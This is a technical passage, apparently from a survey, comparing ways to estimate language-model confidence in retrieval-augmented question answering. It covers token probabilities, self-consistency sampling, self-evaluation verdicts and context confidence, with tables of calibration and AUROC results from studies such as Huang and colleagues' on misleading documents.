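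The kind of post-training also affects calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B further in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce example answers, gave an average calibration error of 3.4%, while reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, left it at 13.5%. The training data covered the same tasks as the test, so the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar questions.

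### Models follow the document less when their own answer is more probable

Models tend to follow a document less when their own answer is more probable, and token probability correction builds on this tendency. To measure it, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 the ClashEval questions without a document and computed the probability of each answer from the average logarithm of its token probabilities. They then sorted the questions into ten equal probability bands, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and measured how often the model adopted the document's answer in each band.

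The tendency appeared in all six domains, with fitted slopes from −0.1 to −0.45. A model that is almost certain of its own answer therefore follows the document about 10 to 45 percentage points less often than one that gives its answer a probability near zero. The effect of confidence was relatively large for questions about dates and small for news.

The result is a correlation, because the researchers didn't alter the models' confidence. Something else about the questions, such as how well known the subject is, could affect both confidence and the use of the document. The prompt matters too. GPT-4 followed documents less often, and the rate fell more steeply as its confidence rose, when the prompt encouraged it to use its own judgement than when the prompt required strict adherence to the text.

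The slopes also describe only the model's behaviour, and a model can stick to a wrong answer as firmly as to a right one. Whether the probability is a good guide depends on how often the confident answers are right. Wu and colleagues' figures for answers given without a document are discouraging:

| Domain | GPT-4o: accuracy / average probability | Llama-3: accuracy / average probability |
|---|---|---|
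| Drug doses | 57.8 / 81.8 | 31.7 / 79.3 |
| Locations | 57.5 / 87.7 | 29.0 / 85.3 |
| Names | 44.5 / 84.7 | 16.5 / 77.0 |
| News | 8.8 / 46.9 | 7.1 / 60.8 |
| Olympic records | 62.8 / 49.8 | 37.7 / 75.7 |
| Years | 54.0 / 77.3 | 16.0 / 72.0 |
| All | 46.7 / 67.5 | 22.8 / 73.2 |

Llama-3's answers had an average probability of 73.2%, but only 22.8% of them were right. For the average to be that high, at least 46% of the answers must have a probability above InternalConf's 50% threshold. More than half of the answers that InternalConf would keep are therefore wrong, however well the probabilities rank them.

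The news questions are a useful check because the articles date from March 2024 and the researchers chose questions that a model cannot properly answer without a document. GPT-3.5's average probability was 23.2% on these questions, compared with 57.3% overall, but Llama-3's was still 60.8%.

GPT-4o was overconfident by 40 points on names and underconfident by 13 points on Olympic records, its most accurate domain, so a threshold that suits one domain will be wrong for the other. The answer format may contribute to this difference, because the later tokens of a name are often easy to predict from the first, which raises the average token probability, while each digit of a record time can be uncertain.

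Sequence probability works better within a single question set. Huang and colleagues measured AUROCs between 66.8% and 87.4% for internal confidence across their three models and six question sets, all well above the 50% expected by chance.

### Thresholds on the whole answer or on single tokens

The token-level version of InternalConf, known as FLARE or ActiveRAG, turns to the document if any single token's probability falls below the threshold, without combining the probabilities. In the invented examples above, the lowest token probabilities are 60%, 90% and 5%, so a 50% threshold keeps the first two answers and rejects the guess. The geometric mean led to the same decisions, but the guess fell only just below the threshold.

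The table compares the two approaches by situated faithfulness score, averaged over the six question sets, and by accuracy with correct and wrong documents:

| Model | Threshold on | Score | Correct documents | Wrong documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | whole answer | 74.3 | 82.6 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | single tokens | 74.0 | 81.5 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | whole answer | 66.9 | 81.4 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | single tokens | 66.4 | 79.0 | 53.8 |

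Huang and colleagues describe the whole-answer threshold as slightly better, but differences of 0.3 and 0.5 points are too small to establish that. The ranking also varies between question sets. With GPT-4o mini, the whole-answer version scored 2.2 points higher on FreshQA and 0.9 points lower on NaturalQA.

The last two columns suggest that Huang and colleagues did not score whole answers by the geometric mean of their token probabilities, at least not with the same threshold as the token-level rule. The lowest token probability can never be higher than the geometric mean, so with that score and a shared threshold, the token-level rule would have turned to the document at least as often as the whole-answer rule. It seems to have done so less often, since it was less accurate with correct documents and more accurate with wrong ones. No question set shows the opposite pattern for either model.

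The plain product would explain this, because it can never be higher than the lowest token probability. A lower threshold for single tokens would explain it too. If InternalConf did use the product, its published scores come from a rule that is stricter with long answers. In that case, a developer who copies the 50% threshold but uses an average would keep more of the model's own answers than the original rule did.

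### Which models still provide token probabilities

All these scores require token probabilities, which APIs usually return as logarithms called *logprobs*. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read them directly. With a commercial model, access depends on the provider, and providers restrict it for several newer models.

OpenAI's developer documentation page *Create chat completion* warns that supported settings differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes having to remove the request for logprobs when switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and a reply says that no OpenAI reasoning model has offered them since o1-preview. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message that a request to a GPT-5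 model can produce: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

Switching off reasoning partly solves this. The developer post *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that both models then returned token probabilities, but the list came back empty when the output also had to follow a fixed data format. This is inconvenient for the method, since a fixed format is an easy way to keep extra words out of the answer.

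Google's interfaces can also differ from one another. In the Google forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a request for logprobs made through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply confirmed that this interface did not yet support logprobs, which leaves open whether Google's native interface did.

These restrictions help explain why much of the recent evidence on sequence probability comes from open models, many of them small. Because of them, a developer who moves from GPT-4o to a newer model may have to either turn reasoning off to keep using InternalConf in this form or replace the token probabilities with a score that needs only the model's written answers.

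## Self-consistency and self-evaluation as alternatives

A program that can't read token probabilities can still measure confidence by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often the same answer comes back, or by asking the model whether its answer is correct. InternalConf can use either result as its score. InternalEval, another of the five rules, relies on the model's assessment of its own answer.

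### Counting repeated answers

*Self-consistency* is the share of repeated samples that give the most common answer. The program sends the model the question k times with random sampling on, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and divides the size of the largest group by k.

Suppose k is 10 and the question is the one about Richard Daley. The model answers "Chicago" six times, "Chicago, Illinois" once, "Boston" twice and "Philadelphia" once. The first seven answers form one group, so the internal answer is Chicago, with a self-consistency of 70%. This is above a 50% threshold, so the system keeps the answer.

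Grouping answers by meaning solves the wording problem that affects sequence probability. In the earlier 30 mg example, which had three wordings, self-consistency would be about 90%, although the most likely wording had a probability of only 45%. Simple text matching is often enough for short answers, and *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses a separate model to judge whether two answers mean the same. On three sets of open-ended questions, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that scores based on logical relations between answers were generally better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than scores based on numerical similarity of meaning.

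A program that records the internal answer before drawing the samples should use the share of samples that match that answer, because the largest group of samples may give a different one.

The number of samples limits the resolution of the score. With ten samples, the score can only be a multiple of 10%, so thresholds of 50% and 59% lead to the same decisions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares an answer with three extra samples, so the score can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

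Chance also matters more when k is small. If a model gives an answer 60% of the time in the long run, there is a 37% chance that ten samples will contain it five times or fewer. With a 50% threshold, the system would then replace an answer it should have kept. With 100 samples, the chance of this error is less than 3%. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA question set, used 100 samples per question. More frequent answers were more often right for every model tested, and for OpenAI's o1-preview the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy.

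The other setting is the *temperature*, which controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 100%. Suppose a model gives three one-token answers probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20% at temperature 1. The leading answer's probability becomes 55% at temperature 0.5 and 39% at temperature 2. A 50% threshold would therefore keep the answer at temperature 0.5 and reject it at 1 and 2, although the model is the same. Near temperature zero, almost every sample would be identical, so nearly every answer would score 100%.

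*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) measured this effect. Average self-consistency fell from 66% at temperature 0.2 to 30% at temperature 2.0. Accuracy stayed at about 37% up to a temperature of roughly 1.6, so most of the fall in self-consistency did not reflect a fall in accuracy. Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023), in *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, found that the best temperature for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model also differed between sets of reasoning questions. A self-consistency threshold is therefore hard to reuse without the k and temperature used to set it.

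### The difference from majority voting

"Self-consistency" is also the name of a method for improving answers by sampling several lines of reasoning and returning the most common final answer, whatever its share. If ten samples give Chicago four times, Boston three times and Philadelphia three times, this method returns Chicago. InternalConf with a 50% threshold would instead take the document's answer, because Chicago's share is only 40%.

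Good settings for voting may not be good settings for a confidence score. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that voting over many samples often works best at a temperature near 1, even though single answers become less accurate as the temperature rises. With few samples, a lower temperature is better. These results are about the accuracy of the winning answer, not about whether its share separates right answers from wrong ones. That separation can be weak, since models are often consistent and wrong, as Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*

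### Sequence probability and self-consistency tie once the thresholds are tuned

Huang and colleagues tested both scores in InternalConf with Llama-3-8B. They first used a 50% threshold for each, then chose a separate threshold for each question set using labelled questions. The table gives the situated faithfulness scores:

| Question set | Sequence probability, 50% | Self-consistency, 50% | Sequence probability, tuned | Self-consistency, tuned |
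|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 77.3 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| FreshQA | 46.5 | 42.5 | 51.0 | 50.2 |
| ClashEval | 44.7 | 38.3 | 46.5 | 49.7 |
| TriviaQA | 73.8 | 72.7 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| PopQA | 58.5 | 54.5 | 62.5 | 61.3 |
| NaturalQA | 51.3 | 49.9 | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| Average | 58.7 | 55.7 | 60.6 | 60.7 |

At 50%, self-consistency was worse than sequence probability on all six sets. It was 8 points less accurate with correct documents (65.9% against 74.1%) and 2 points more accurate with wrong ones (45.4% against 43.3%). This would be expected if self-consistency tended to give higher values, causing the rule to keep more of the model's own answers, including many wrong ones.

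One possible reason is that self-consistency groups different wordings of the same answer. At temperature 1, the share of samples with one exact wording approximates the product of that wording's token probabilities, and adding the other wordings can only raise the share. A lower temperature would usually raise it further.

With tuned thresholds, the averages differ by 0.1 points. The two scores therefore seem to rank the model's answers about equally well but on different scales, so a 50% threshold means something different for each. The evidence that they rank answers equally well is indirect, because the test uses only one tuned threshold per set.

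A larger experiment with real search results supports the same conclusion. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) used confidence scores to decide when Llama-3.1-8B should retrieve documents. They trained a classifier on each score, which serves the same purpose as a tuned threshold, and tested it on 500 questions from each of six sets. Averaged over the sets, accuracy was 39.4% with either of two scores based on repeated samples, and 39.3% and 39.2% with two scores based on how spread out the model's token probabilities were. Always retrieving gave 38.4%, so the choice of score made less difference than using a score instead of always retrieving.

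Sampling does have a clear advantage for some models, such as the two small Llama models that Ou and colleagues tested.

### Asking the model whether it is right

*Self-evaluation* is the model's own judgement of an answer. It has three common forms:

- *A verdict*: the model classifies the answer as true or false.
- *The probability of "true"*, or P(True): the program asks for the same verdict but reads the probability the model assigns to the word "True".
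- *A stated percentage*: the model writes a number from 0 to 100, either along with its answer or in a later reply.

A verdict, as used in InternalEval, is the easiest to use, but it has no threshold for the developer to raise if the model accepts too many of its own answers. P(True) has a threshold but needs a token probability. If token probabilities are unavailable, the program can ask the model for the verdict several times and count how often it is "True". Wang and colleagues include this method in their study of questions with several correct answers.

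Stated percentages can be read from a model's text output alone, but they tend to cluster near the top of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results for instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) also found that models across families stated high confidence in wrong answers. With such a model, a rule with a 50% threshold would almost always keep the model's own answer over the document's.

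InternalEval, which uses the verdict instead of InternalConf's sequence probability, averaged 1.7 points lower than InternalConf with GPT-4o, 1.9 lower with GPT-4o mini and 4.6 lower with Llama-3-8B, the smallest model.

### Training the model to judge its answers

Llama-3-8B's main fault in judging its own answers was leniency. On TriviaQA, it accepted 88% of its right answers but rejected only 37% of its wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tried to correct this by having the model answer a set of training questions, labelling each answer as right or wrong, and fine-tuning the model to predict the labels.

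The table shows the results before and after training. The last column is InternalEval's situated faithfulness score.

| Question set | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Verdicts correct (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 88 → 77 | 37 → 76 | 73 → 77 | 70.4 → 71.6 |
| PopQA | 88 → 57 | 47 → 89 | 65 → 76 | 54.5 → 60.7 |
| NaturalQA | 85 → 56 | 39 → 89 | 59 → 75 | 49.5 → 55.7 |
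| FreshQA | 71 → 38 | 38 → 97 | 49 → 77 | 39.9 → 52.3 |
| RedditQA | 85 → 13 | 54 → 100 | 78 → 33 | 75.6 → 51.7 |
| ClashEval | 57 → 12 | 51 → 99 | 52 → 21 (as published) | 35.0 → 50.0 |

Training made the model judge its own answers much more strictly on every dataset, which helped where many of them were wrong. But on RedditQA, where 76.7% of its internal answers were right, the trained model rejected most of the right ones too, and the share of correct verdicts fell from 78% to 33%. As a result, InternalEval used the document for almost every question, and its score fell to nearly 50%.

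Huang and colleagues present RedditQA as an example of poor generalisation to unfamiliar questions, but their paper also lists it among the three training sets, so it is unclear whether its questions were unfamiliar. Accuracy on FreshQA, which was not in training, rose from 49% to 77%. Part of that gain came simply from rejecting more answers, since a judge that rejected every answer would have been right on 67% of the FreshQA questions.

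On ClashEval, the published share of correct verdicts fell from 52% to 21%, but the final score rose from 35 to 50. The score rose because the trained model rejected nearly all its own answers, so the rule nearly always chose the document's answer. This helped because Llama-3-8B alone answered only 19.3% of the questions correctly. Out of 300 questions, the rule got 102 more right when the document was correct and 12 fewer when it was wrong.

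The 21% appears to be an error. Of the model's answers to these questions, 19.3% were right and 80.7% were wrong. The model accepted 12% of the right answers and rejected 99% of the wrong ones, so the share of correct verdicts should be about 82% (0.193 × 12% + 0.807 × 99%). The same calculation reproduces the published figures for the other five sets to within about one percentage point.

A short derivation confirms this. Let p be the model's internal accuracy, a the share of its right answers that it accepts, and b the share of its wrong answers that it rejects. We assume the model reads documents perfectly.

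- With correct documents, InternalEval gets every question right except those where it keeps a wrong answer, so its accuracy is p + (1 − p)b.
- With wrong documents, it is right only when it keeps a right answer, so its accuracy is pa.
- The average is (p + pa + (1 − p)b)/2. Since pa + (1 − p)b is the share of correct verdicts, the score is the average of the internal accuracy and the share of correct verdicts.

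For ClashEval after training, this gives (19.3 + 82)/2, or about 51, close to the actual score of 50.0. With 21% correct verdicts, the score would be about 20. The results are therefore consistent. The judge became more accurate on ClashEval almost entirely because it output "False" for everything.

Training raised InternalEval's average over all six sets from 54.1 to 57.0, still below the 58.7 that InternalConf reached with sequence probability and no training. The gain is limited because a judge that learns how often a model is wrong on its training questions can be just as strict on a subject the model knows well.

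### Combining self-evaluation with repeated samples

A program can also use both methods at once. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues have the model assess each sampled answer and give higher-confidence answers more weight in the vote. If the model answers Boston in three of five samples, each with a weight of 15%, and Chicago in the other two, each with a weight of 27.5%, Boston wins the ordinary vote, but Chicago wins the weighted one by 55% to 45%.

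They tested this on reasoning questions with nine open models. When P(True) supplied the weights, ordinary voting needed 18.6 samples on average to match the accuracy of a weighted vote with 10. Weights from a true-or-false verdict helped much less, and ordinary voting needed only 11.1 samples to match that vote. Yet after rescaling, the verdict had the lowest calibration error of the methods tested, at 0.5%, compared with 3.0% for P(True).

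Weighted voting needs a score that separates right from wrong answers to the *same* question. If a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, scores of 95% for every easy answer and 5% for every hard one are perfectly calibrated. But they give all the candidates for a question the same weight, so they can't change the vote.

InternalConf, by contrast, has one internal answer per question and must decide which questions to trust it on, so the score in this example would suit it very well. P(True)'s advantage in weighted voting therefore doesn't show that it is the best signal for choosing between an internal answer and a document. Weighting votes by P(True) could still improve the internal answer before the rule is applied.

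### Which method separates right from wrong answers best

Recent comparisons favour repeated samples over self-evaluation, though by very different margins. Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, asked models 1,000 Japanese questions that require combining facts. They scored the confidence in each supporting fact, not in the final answer. The table gives the expected calibration error in per cent:

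| Confidence score | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 9.5 | not available | not available |
| Share of 10 samples | 17.2 | 19.0 | 10.7 |
| Stated percentage | 29.7 | 31.6 | 50.8 |

For GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick, much of the gap between sampling and stated percentages comes from how the scores are scaled. After the researchers rescaled the scores using labelled data, stated percentages were slightly better calibrated than sampling for both models. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, stated percentages still had an error of 32.6% and were much worse than sampling at separating right facts from wrong ones.

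The gap was larger on questions about tables. With Llama-3.3-70B, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found an AUROC of 52% to 57%, barely above chance, for stated percentages and P(True). Three methods that compare several answers reached about 74% to 75%. Rescaling the confidence scores can't fix a low AUROC, because it doesn't improve the order of the answers.

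Other results show little difference between methods. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports broadly similar AUROCs for several methods on mathematics, code and factual questions. Ding compared three scores for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for stated percentages and 0.19 for P(True), but the sample was too small to tell whether the scores really differ. Combining the three gave a correlation of 0.30, no better than self-consistency alone, but reduced calibration error to 13%, from 30% or more for each single score.

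Comparing calibration error across models needs more care because the error also depends on accuracy. A model that states 100% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of 10% if it answers 90% of the questions correctly, and 50% if it answers half correctly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found that the model with the lower calibration error often lost its lead once they controlled for accuracy. This held for stated percentages, P(True) and self-consistency. A low calibration error on an easy question set is therefore weak evidence that a method will help the same model on a hard one.

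### Model calls and access

The methods differ more clearly in cost than in accuracy. The table counts the calls needed beyond the one that produces the internal answer:

| Confidence score | Extra model calls | What the program must be able to read |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0 | probabilities of the answer's tokens |
| Self-consistency with k samples | k − 1 | text only |
| True-or-false verdict | 1 | text only |
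| P(True) | 1 | probability of one token |
| Stated percentage | 0 with the answer, 1 afterwards | text only |

InternalConf needs ten calls to get the internal answer and its score with ten samples, or one call with sequence probability. Using the document takes one more call in either case. The program can run the ten samples in parallel, so the waiting time grows less than the number of calls. Grouping the answers may take further calls if text matching isn't enough.

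More elaborate consistency checks require even more model calls. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested Rowen, a method that compares answers across languages and models. Its versions averaged between 29 and 80 model calls per question. On TriviaQA, Rowen reached 65.6% accuracy, compared with 65.0% for a score based on token probabilities, which needed fewer than two calls.

Self-evaluation adds few tokens even after long reasoning. In experiments by Taubenfeld and colleagues, the follow-up prompt added about 20 tokens and the reply one, while the original response usually had hundreds. Self-consistency generates a whole response for each sample. If a reasoning model writes 1,000 tokens before each answer, ten samples take 10,000 tokens, and many of the models whose token probabilities are unavailable are reasoning models.

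Access to token probabilities can also depend on the hosting service. Ishii and colleagues couldn't measure them for Llama 4 Maverick and Phi-4, although both have open weights, because the Azure service they used didn't return them. A developer can then run the model on other hardware, pay for repeated samples or settle for the model's verdict on its own answer. With GPT-4o, InternalEval came within two points of InternalConf, so one extra call for a verdict may be enough for a model like that. For a model like Llama-3-8B, repeated samples are probably worth paying for if the developer has labelled questions for tuning the threshold. Self-consistency beat the verdict by only 1.6 points with the threshold at 50%, but by 6.6 with tuned thresholds.

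## Why confidence in the context says little about whether the document is right

Two of the five rules, ContextConf and token probability correction, rely on *context confidence*, the sequence probability of the answer that the model reads from the document.

Huang and colleagues measured the AUROC and ECE of both kinds of confidence for all three models and six question sets. The first table shows AUROC as a percentage, with internal confidence before the slash and context confidence after it. Random ranking would give 50%.

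| Question set | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 84.3 / 46.4 | 82.1 / 52.4 | 78.6 / 50.3 |
| PopQA | 86.2 / 41.5 | 83.0 / 43.2 | 80.5 / 49.2 |
| NaturalQA | 74.2 / 57.0 | 76.4 / 56.7 | 70.2 / 54.5 |
| FreshQA | 80.0 / 56.1 | 78.6 / 50.2 | 76.2 / 57.8 |
| RedditQA | 71.8 / 63.7 | 87.4 / 48.1 | 66.8 / 54.9 |
| ClashEval | 83.8 / 56.4 | 76.1 / 61.8 | 74.7 / 56.7 |
| Average | 80.1 / 53.5 | 80.6 / 52.1 | 74.5 / 53.9 |

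Internal confidence ranks answers better than context confidence in all 18 comparisons. Its AUROC ranges from 66.8% to 87.4%, compared with 41.5% to 63.7% for context confidence. For GPT-4o, the gap is 8 points on RedditQA and 45 points on PopQA.

The second table gives the ECE in the same format. Lower is better.

| Question set | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.5 / 36.3 | 7.7 / 37.9 | 13.6 / 40.8 |
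| PopQA | 9.4 / 39.9 | 11.7 / 41.9 | 23.9 / 41.8 |
| NaturalQA | 18.2 / 30.0 | 15.6 / 30.4 | 24.2 / 35.5 |
| FreshQA | 14.2 / 27.4 | 11.6 / 35.1 | 24.4 / 32.5 |
| RedditQA | 10.1 / 32.4 | 15.8 / 45.9 | 18.4 / 43.1 |
| ClashEval | 27.6 / 25.0 | 25.9 / 36.5 | 23.6 / 32.8 |
| Average | 14.3 / 31.8 | 14.7 / 38.0 | 21.4 / 37.8 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 6.5% to 27.6% for internal confidence and 25.0% to 45.9% for context confidence. Context confidence has the lower error only for GPT-4o on ClashEval, at 25.0% against 27.6%. Even there, internal confidence ranks answers far better, with an AUROC of 83.8% against 56.4%.

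On PopQA, the context AUROC of both GPT models is well below 50%. With 300 right and 300 wrong documents, chance would rarely move it more than about 5 points from 50%. The two models therefore seem to give slightly higher probabilities to answers from the wrong documents, possibly because the wrong documents in this set state their answers more plainly than the right ones.

### The model copies its answer from the document

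Suppose one version of a document contains the sentence "Richard Daley was mayor of Chicago for 21 years", and another replaces "Chicago" with "Philadelphia". The question is which city Daley was mayor of for 21 years.

1. The program puts one version of the document and the question into the prompt and tells the model to follow the document.
2. The model finds the sentence that matches the question. Both versions contain it, and only the city differs.
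3. The model copies the city from that sentence. Because the document offers only one candidate, almost all the probability goes to that name.
4. The program records, say, 95% for "Chicago" with the first version and 95% for "Philadelphia" with the second.

The probability would be lower if the sentence were vague, if the document named two cities, or if the answer could be worded in several ways. These all affect how easy the answer is to extract from the document, and a false answer can be as easy to extract as a true one.

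A context answer is normally right only if the document is right and the model reads it correctly. Context confidence can estimate whether the model read the document correctly, but it has little to do with whether the document is right. If half the documents are right and the model reads 95% of them correctly, about 47.5% of its answers are right, even if its 95% confidence exactly matches its reading accuracy.

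The truth can still affect the probability through the model's memory. A model that strongly associates Daley with Chicago may leave some probability on "Chicago" even when the document names Philadelphia. The instruction to follow the document works against this, but GPT-4o's results on RedditQA suggest that memory still has an effect. With the false Reddit posts, ContextConf got 60.2% of the questions right, compared with 12.5% for the ordinary prompt. To do so, it must have rejected around half of the posts or more because the context answer had a low probability. RedditQA is multiple-choice, so the right answer is always among the options in the prompt, which may increase the influence of the model's memory.

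GPT-4o mini doesn't show this effect. On the same posts, it got 13.1% right with ContextConf and 12.5% with the ordinary prompt. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's memory to lower the probability of a false context answer.

Information about a document's source could help show whether the document is right when the answer's probability doesn't. Some systems give each document a credibility score. Huang and colleagues point out that scoring is difficult when sources are anonymous or when a claim has passed through several websites, because its origin is then hard to trace.

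### How much of the poor result comes from the test

Half the documents in the test are wrong by design, and this alone produces a large calibration error. Suppose a model reads 100 documents without a mistake and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. All the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is the difference between 95% and the share of documents that are right:

| Right documents out of 100 | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
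|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 80 | 80% | 15% | 50% |
| 95 | 95% | 0% | 50% |

The model behaves identically in each row. With 50 right documents it looks badly overconfident, and with 95 it looks perfectly calibrated. The AUROC is 50% throughout because all the scores are tied. A low ECE on a trustworthy document collection therefore doesn't show that the score can be used to find the few wrong documents.

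The published context errors of 25% to 46% are about what one would expect from a model that reads confidently and receives wrong documents half the time. They don't predict the error on a company's checked manuals or on a forum full of rumours. The internal ECE doesn't depend on the document reliability rate, since the model gives its internal answer before it sees a document.

Real confidence scores vary from one answer to the next, and if they don't separate right from wrong documents, this variation keeps the ECE above zero. Suppose half the answers have a confidence of 90% and the other half 60%, and 75% are right in each half. The average confidence equals the accuracy of 75%, but both bins are off by 15 points, so the ECE is 15%.

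AUROC doesn't depend on the share of right documents in this way, but two other features of the test affect it. The first is how the researchers made the wrong documents. Most are edited versions of right ones, so they answer the question just as directly. Every document in the test contains an answer, whereas a search engine can also return a page that doesn't answer the question at all. If a model is less sure of the answer it gives from such a page, context confidence can detect the problem.

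The second feature is that each question appears once with a right document and once with a wrong one. Suppose a model assigns its context answers a confidence of 95% on an easy question and 60% on a hard one, whether the document is right or wrong. Across the four answers, the AUROC is 50%. If a search engine instead returns only a right document for the easy question and a wrong one for the hard question, the same scores give an AUROC of 100%, because the one right answer has the higher score.

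This pairing favors internal confidence, which can score well by separating familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, while context confidence gains nothing from doing so. Search engines may well find better pages about well-known subjects, so context confidence could rank answers better in ordinary use than it does here. But the paired design is the right way to test whether context confidence would have been lower if the same question had come with a false document. On most of the sets, it would have been only slightly lower or no lower at all.

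### Asking the model whether the document is right

Huang and colleagues take InternalConf's lead over ContextConf as evidence that models estimate confidence in their own knowledge better than in external information. This fairly describes the probabilities, but the self-evaluation rules, which use the model's judgment of the document (ContextEval) or of its own answer (InternalEval), don't show the same gap.

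The table shows the context rule's score minus the corresponding internal rule's score, in points. The number before the slash is the difference for the two probability rules (ContextConf minus InternalConf), and the number after it is the difference for the two verdict rules (ContextEval minus InternalEval).

| Question set | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | −7.4 / −4.8 | −27.4 / −11.0 | −20.4 / −12.0 |
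| TriviaQA | −21.7 / −7.6 | −26.9 / −10.3 | −18.5 / −7.4 |
| NaturalQA | −11.4 / +1.7 | −8.9 / −3.3 | −3.3 / −1.8 |
| PopQA | −22.7 / +5.5 | −12.8 / +8.8 | −2.7 / +10.4 |
| FreshQA | −9.0 / +5.2 | −11.7 / −0.2 | −4.0 / −1.5 |
| ClashEval | −0.7 / −1.2 | +5.8 / +7.2 | −3.0 / +6.3 |
| Average | −12.2 / −0.2 | −13.7 / −1.5 | −8.7 / −1.0 |

The context rule loses in 17 of 18 cases when it uses probabilities, but wins in 7 when it uses verdicts. The average gap with verdicts is small, but the results differ widely between datasets. With every model, ContextEval beats InternalEval on PopQA and loses to it on TriviaQA and RedditQA.

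PopQA shows this most clearly, because GPT-4o's context probabilities rank right answers below wrong ones and ContextConf scores only 61.0. ContextEval scores 85.0 with the same model and documents, slightly more than InternalConf's 83.7. When the documents are wrong, ContextEval still gets 73.3% of the questions right, so GPT-4o must have rejected most of those documents. It had enough information to recognise them as false, but the probability of the copied answer didn't reflect that.

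The likely reason is that the model can't copy a verdict from the document. To output "True" or "False", it has to compare the document with its own knowledge. ContextEval therefore also tests that knowledge, and can do little to detect a false document on a subject the model has no knowledge of, unless the text is implausible in itself.

Better judgement of documents also explains only part of why the gap closes. Replacing probabilities with verdicts raises the context rule by 10.3 points for both GPT models and lowers the internal rule by less than 2. For Llama-3-8B, it raises the context rule by only 3.1 points and lowers the internal rule by 4.6. So for this model, the smallest, the gap closes mostly because it is bad at judging its own answers.

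The two verdict prompts also present the claim differently, which could affect the comparison. InternalEval labels the answer as the model's, while ContextEval attributes it to a document. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests this more cleanly by placing the same answer in either the model's own message or the user's, then asking how confident the model is that the answer is correct. A similar test with documents would show whether models judge the claim itself or are more lenient towards a particular source.

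A more detailed check can help a newer model, depending on the kind of error. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write down its own answer and the document's, find the claim that caused the conflict, and check that claim against established facts. On passages with a swapped name, accuracy rose from 58.4% with ordinary retrieval to 88.0%. On passages with altered dates, it rose only from 68.8% to 71.3%, an increase within the margin of error. A wrong date may be harder to recognise than a wrong name.

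These accuracies are not comparable with those for wrong documents in the main test. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 44.7% of questions correctly without any passage but 63.0% with the altered passages and ordinary retrieval, averaged over four kinds of alteration. Many of the altered passages must therefore still have helped it find the right answer.

### Separating faithfulness from truth

An answer is faithful if it matches the document and correct if it matches the world. Yuan, Zhang and Kao (2025), in *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models*, developed a method called CRUX that measures how much the document influences the answer. The program samples ten answers with the document and ten without it, then groups the answers that mean the same thing. It computes two numbers:

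- *Entropy reduction* is how much less the answers vary when the model has the document. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. It is zero if all the answers agree.
- *Unified consistency* is how similar all 20 answers are to each other.

A small neural network then combines the two numbers into a confidence score.

The Daley question shows what each number can detect. Suppose the model, without a document, answers "Chicago" seven times, "Boston" twice and "Philadelphia" once, which gives an entropy of 0.80. With a document, it gives that document's answer all ten times, so the entropy is zero. For simplicity, the last column counts pairs of identical answers, whereas CRUX would compare their meanings.

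| City in the document | Entropy without / with document | Entropy reduction | Pairs that agree, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago (right) | 0.80 / 0 | 0.80 | 137 (72%) |
| Philadelphia (wrong) | 0.80 / 0 | 0.80 | 77 (41%) |

Both documents reduce entropy by the same amount, because the model answers as consistently with the false one as with the true one. But agreement among all 20 answers falls with the false document, because the answers from memory contradict it.

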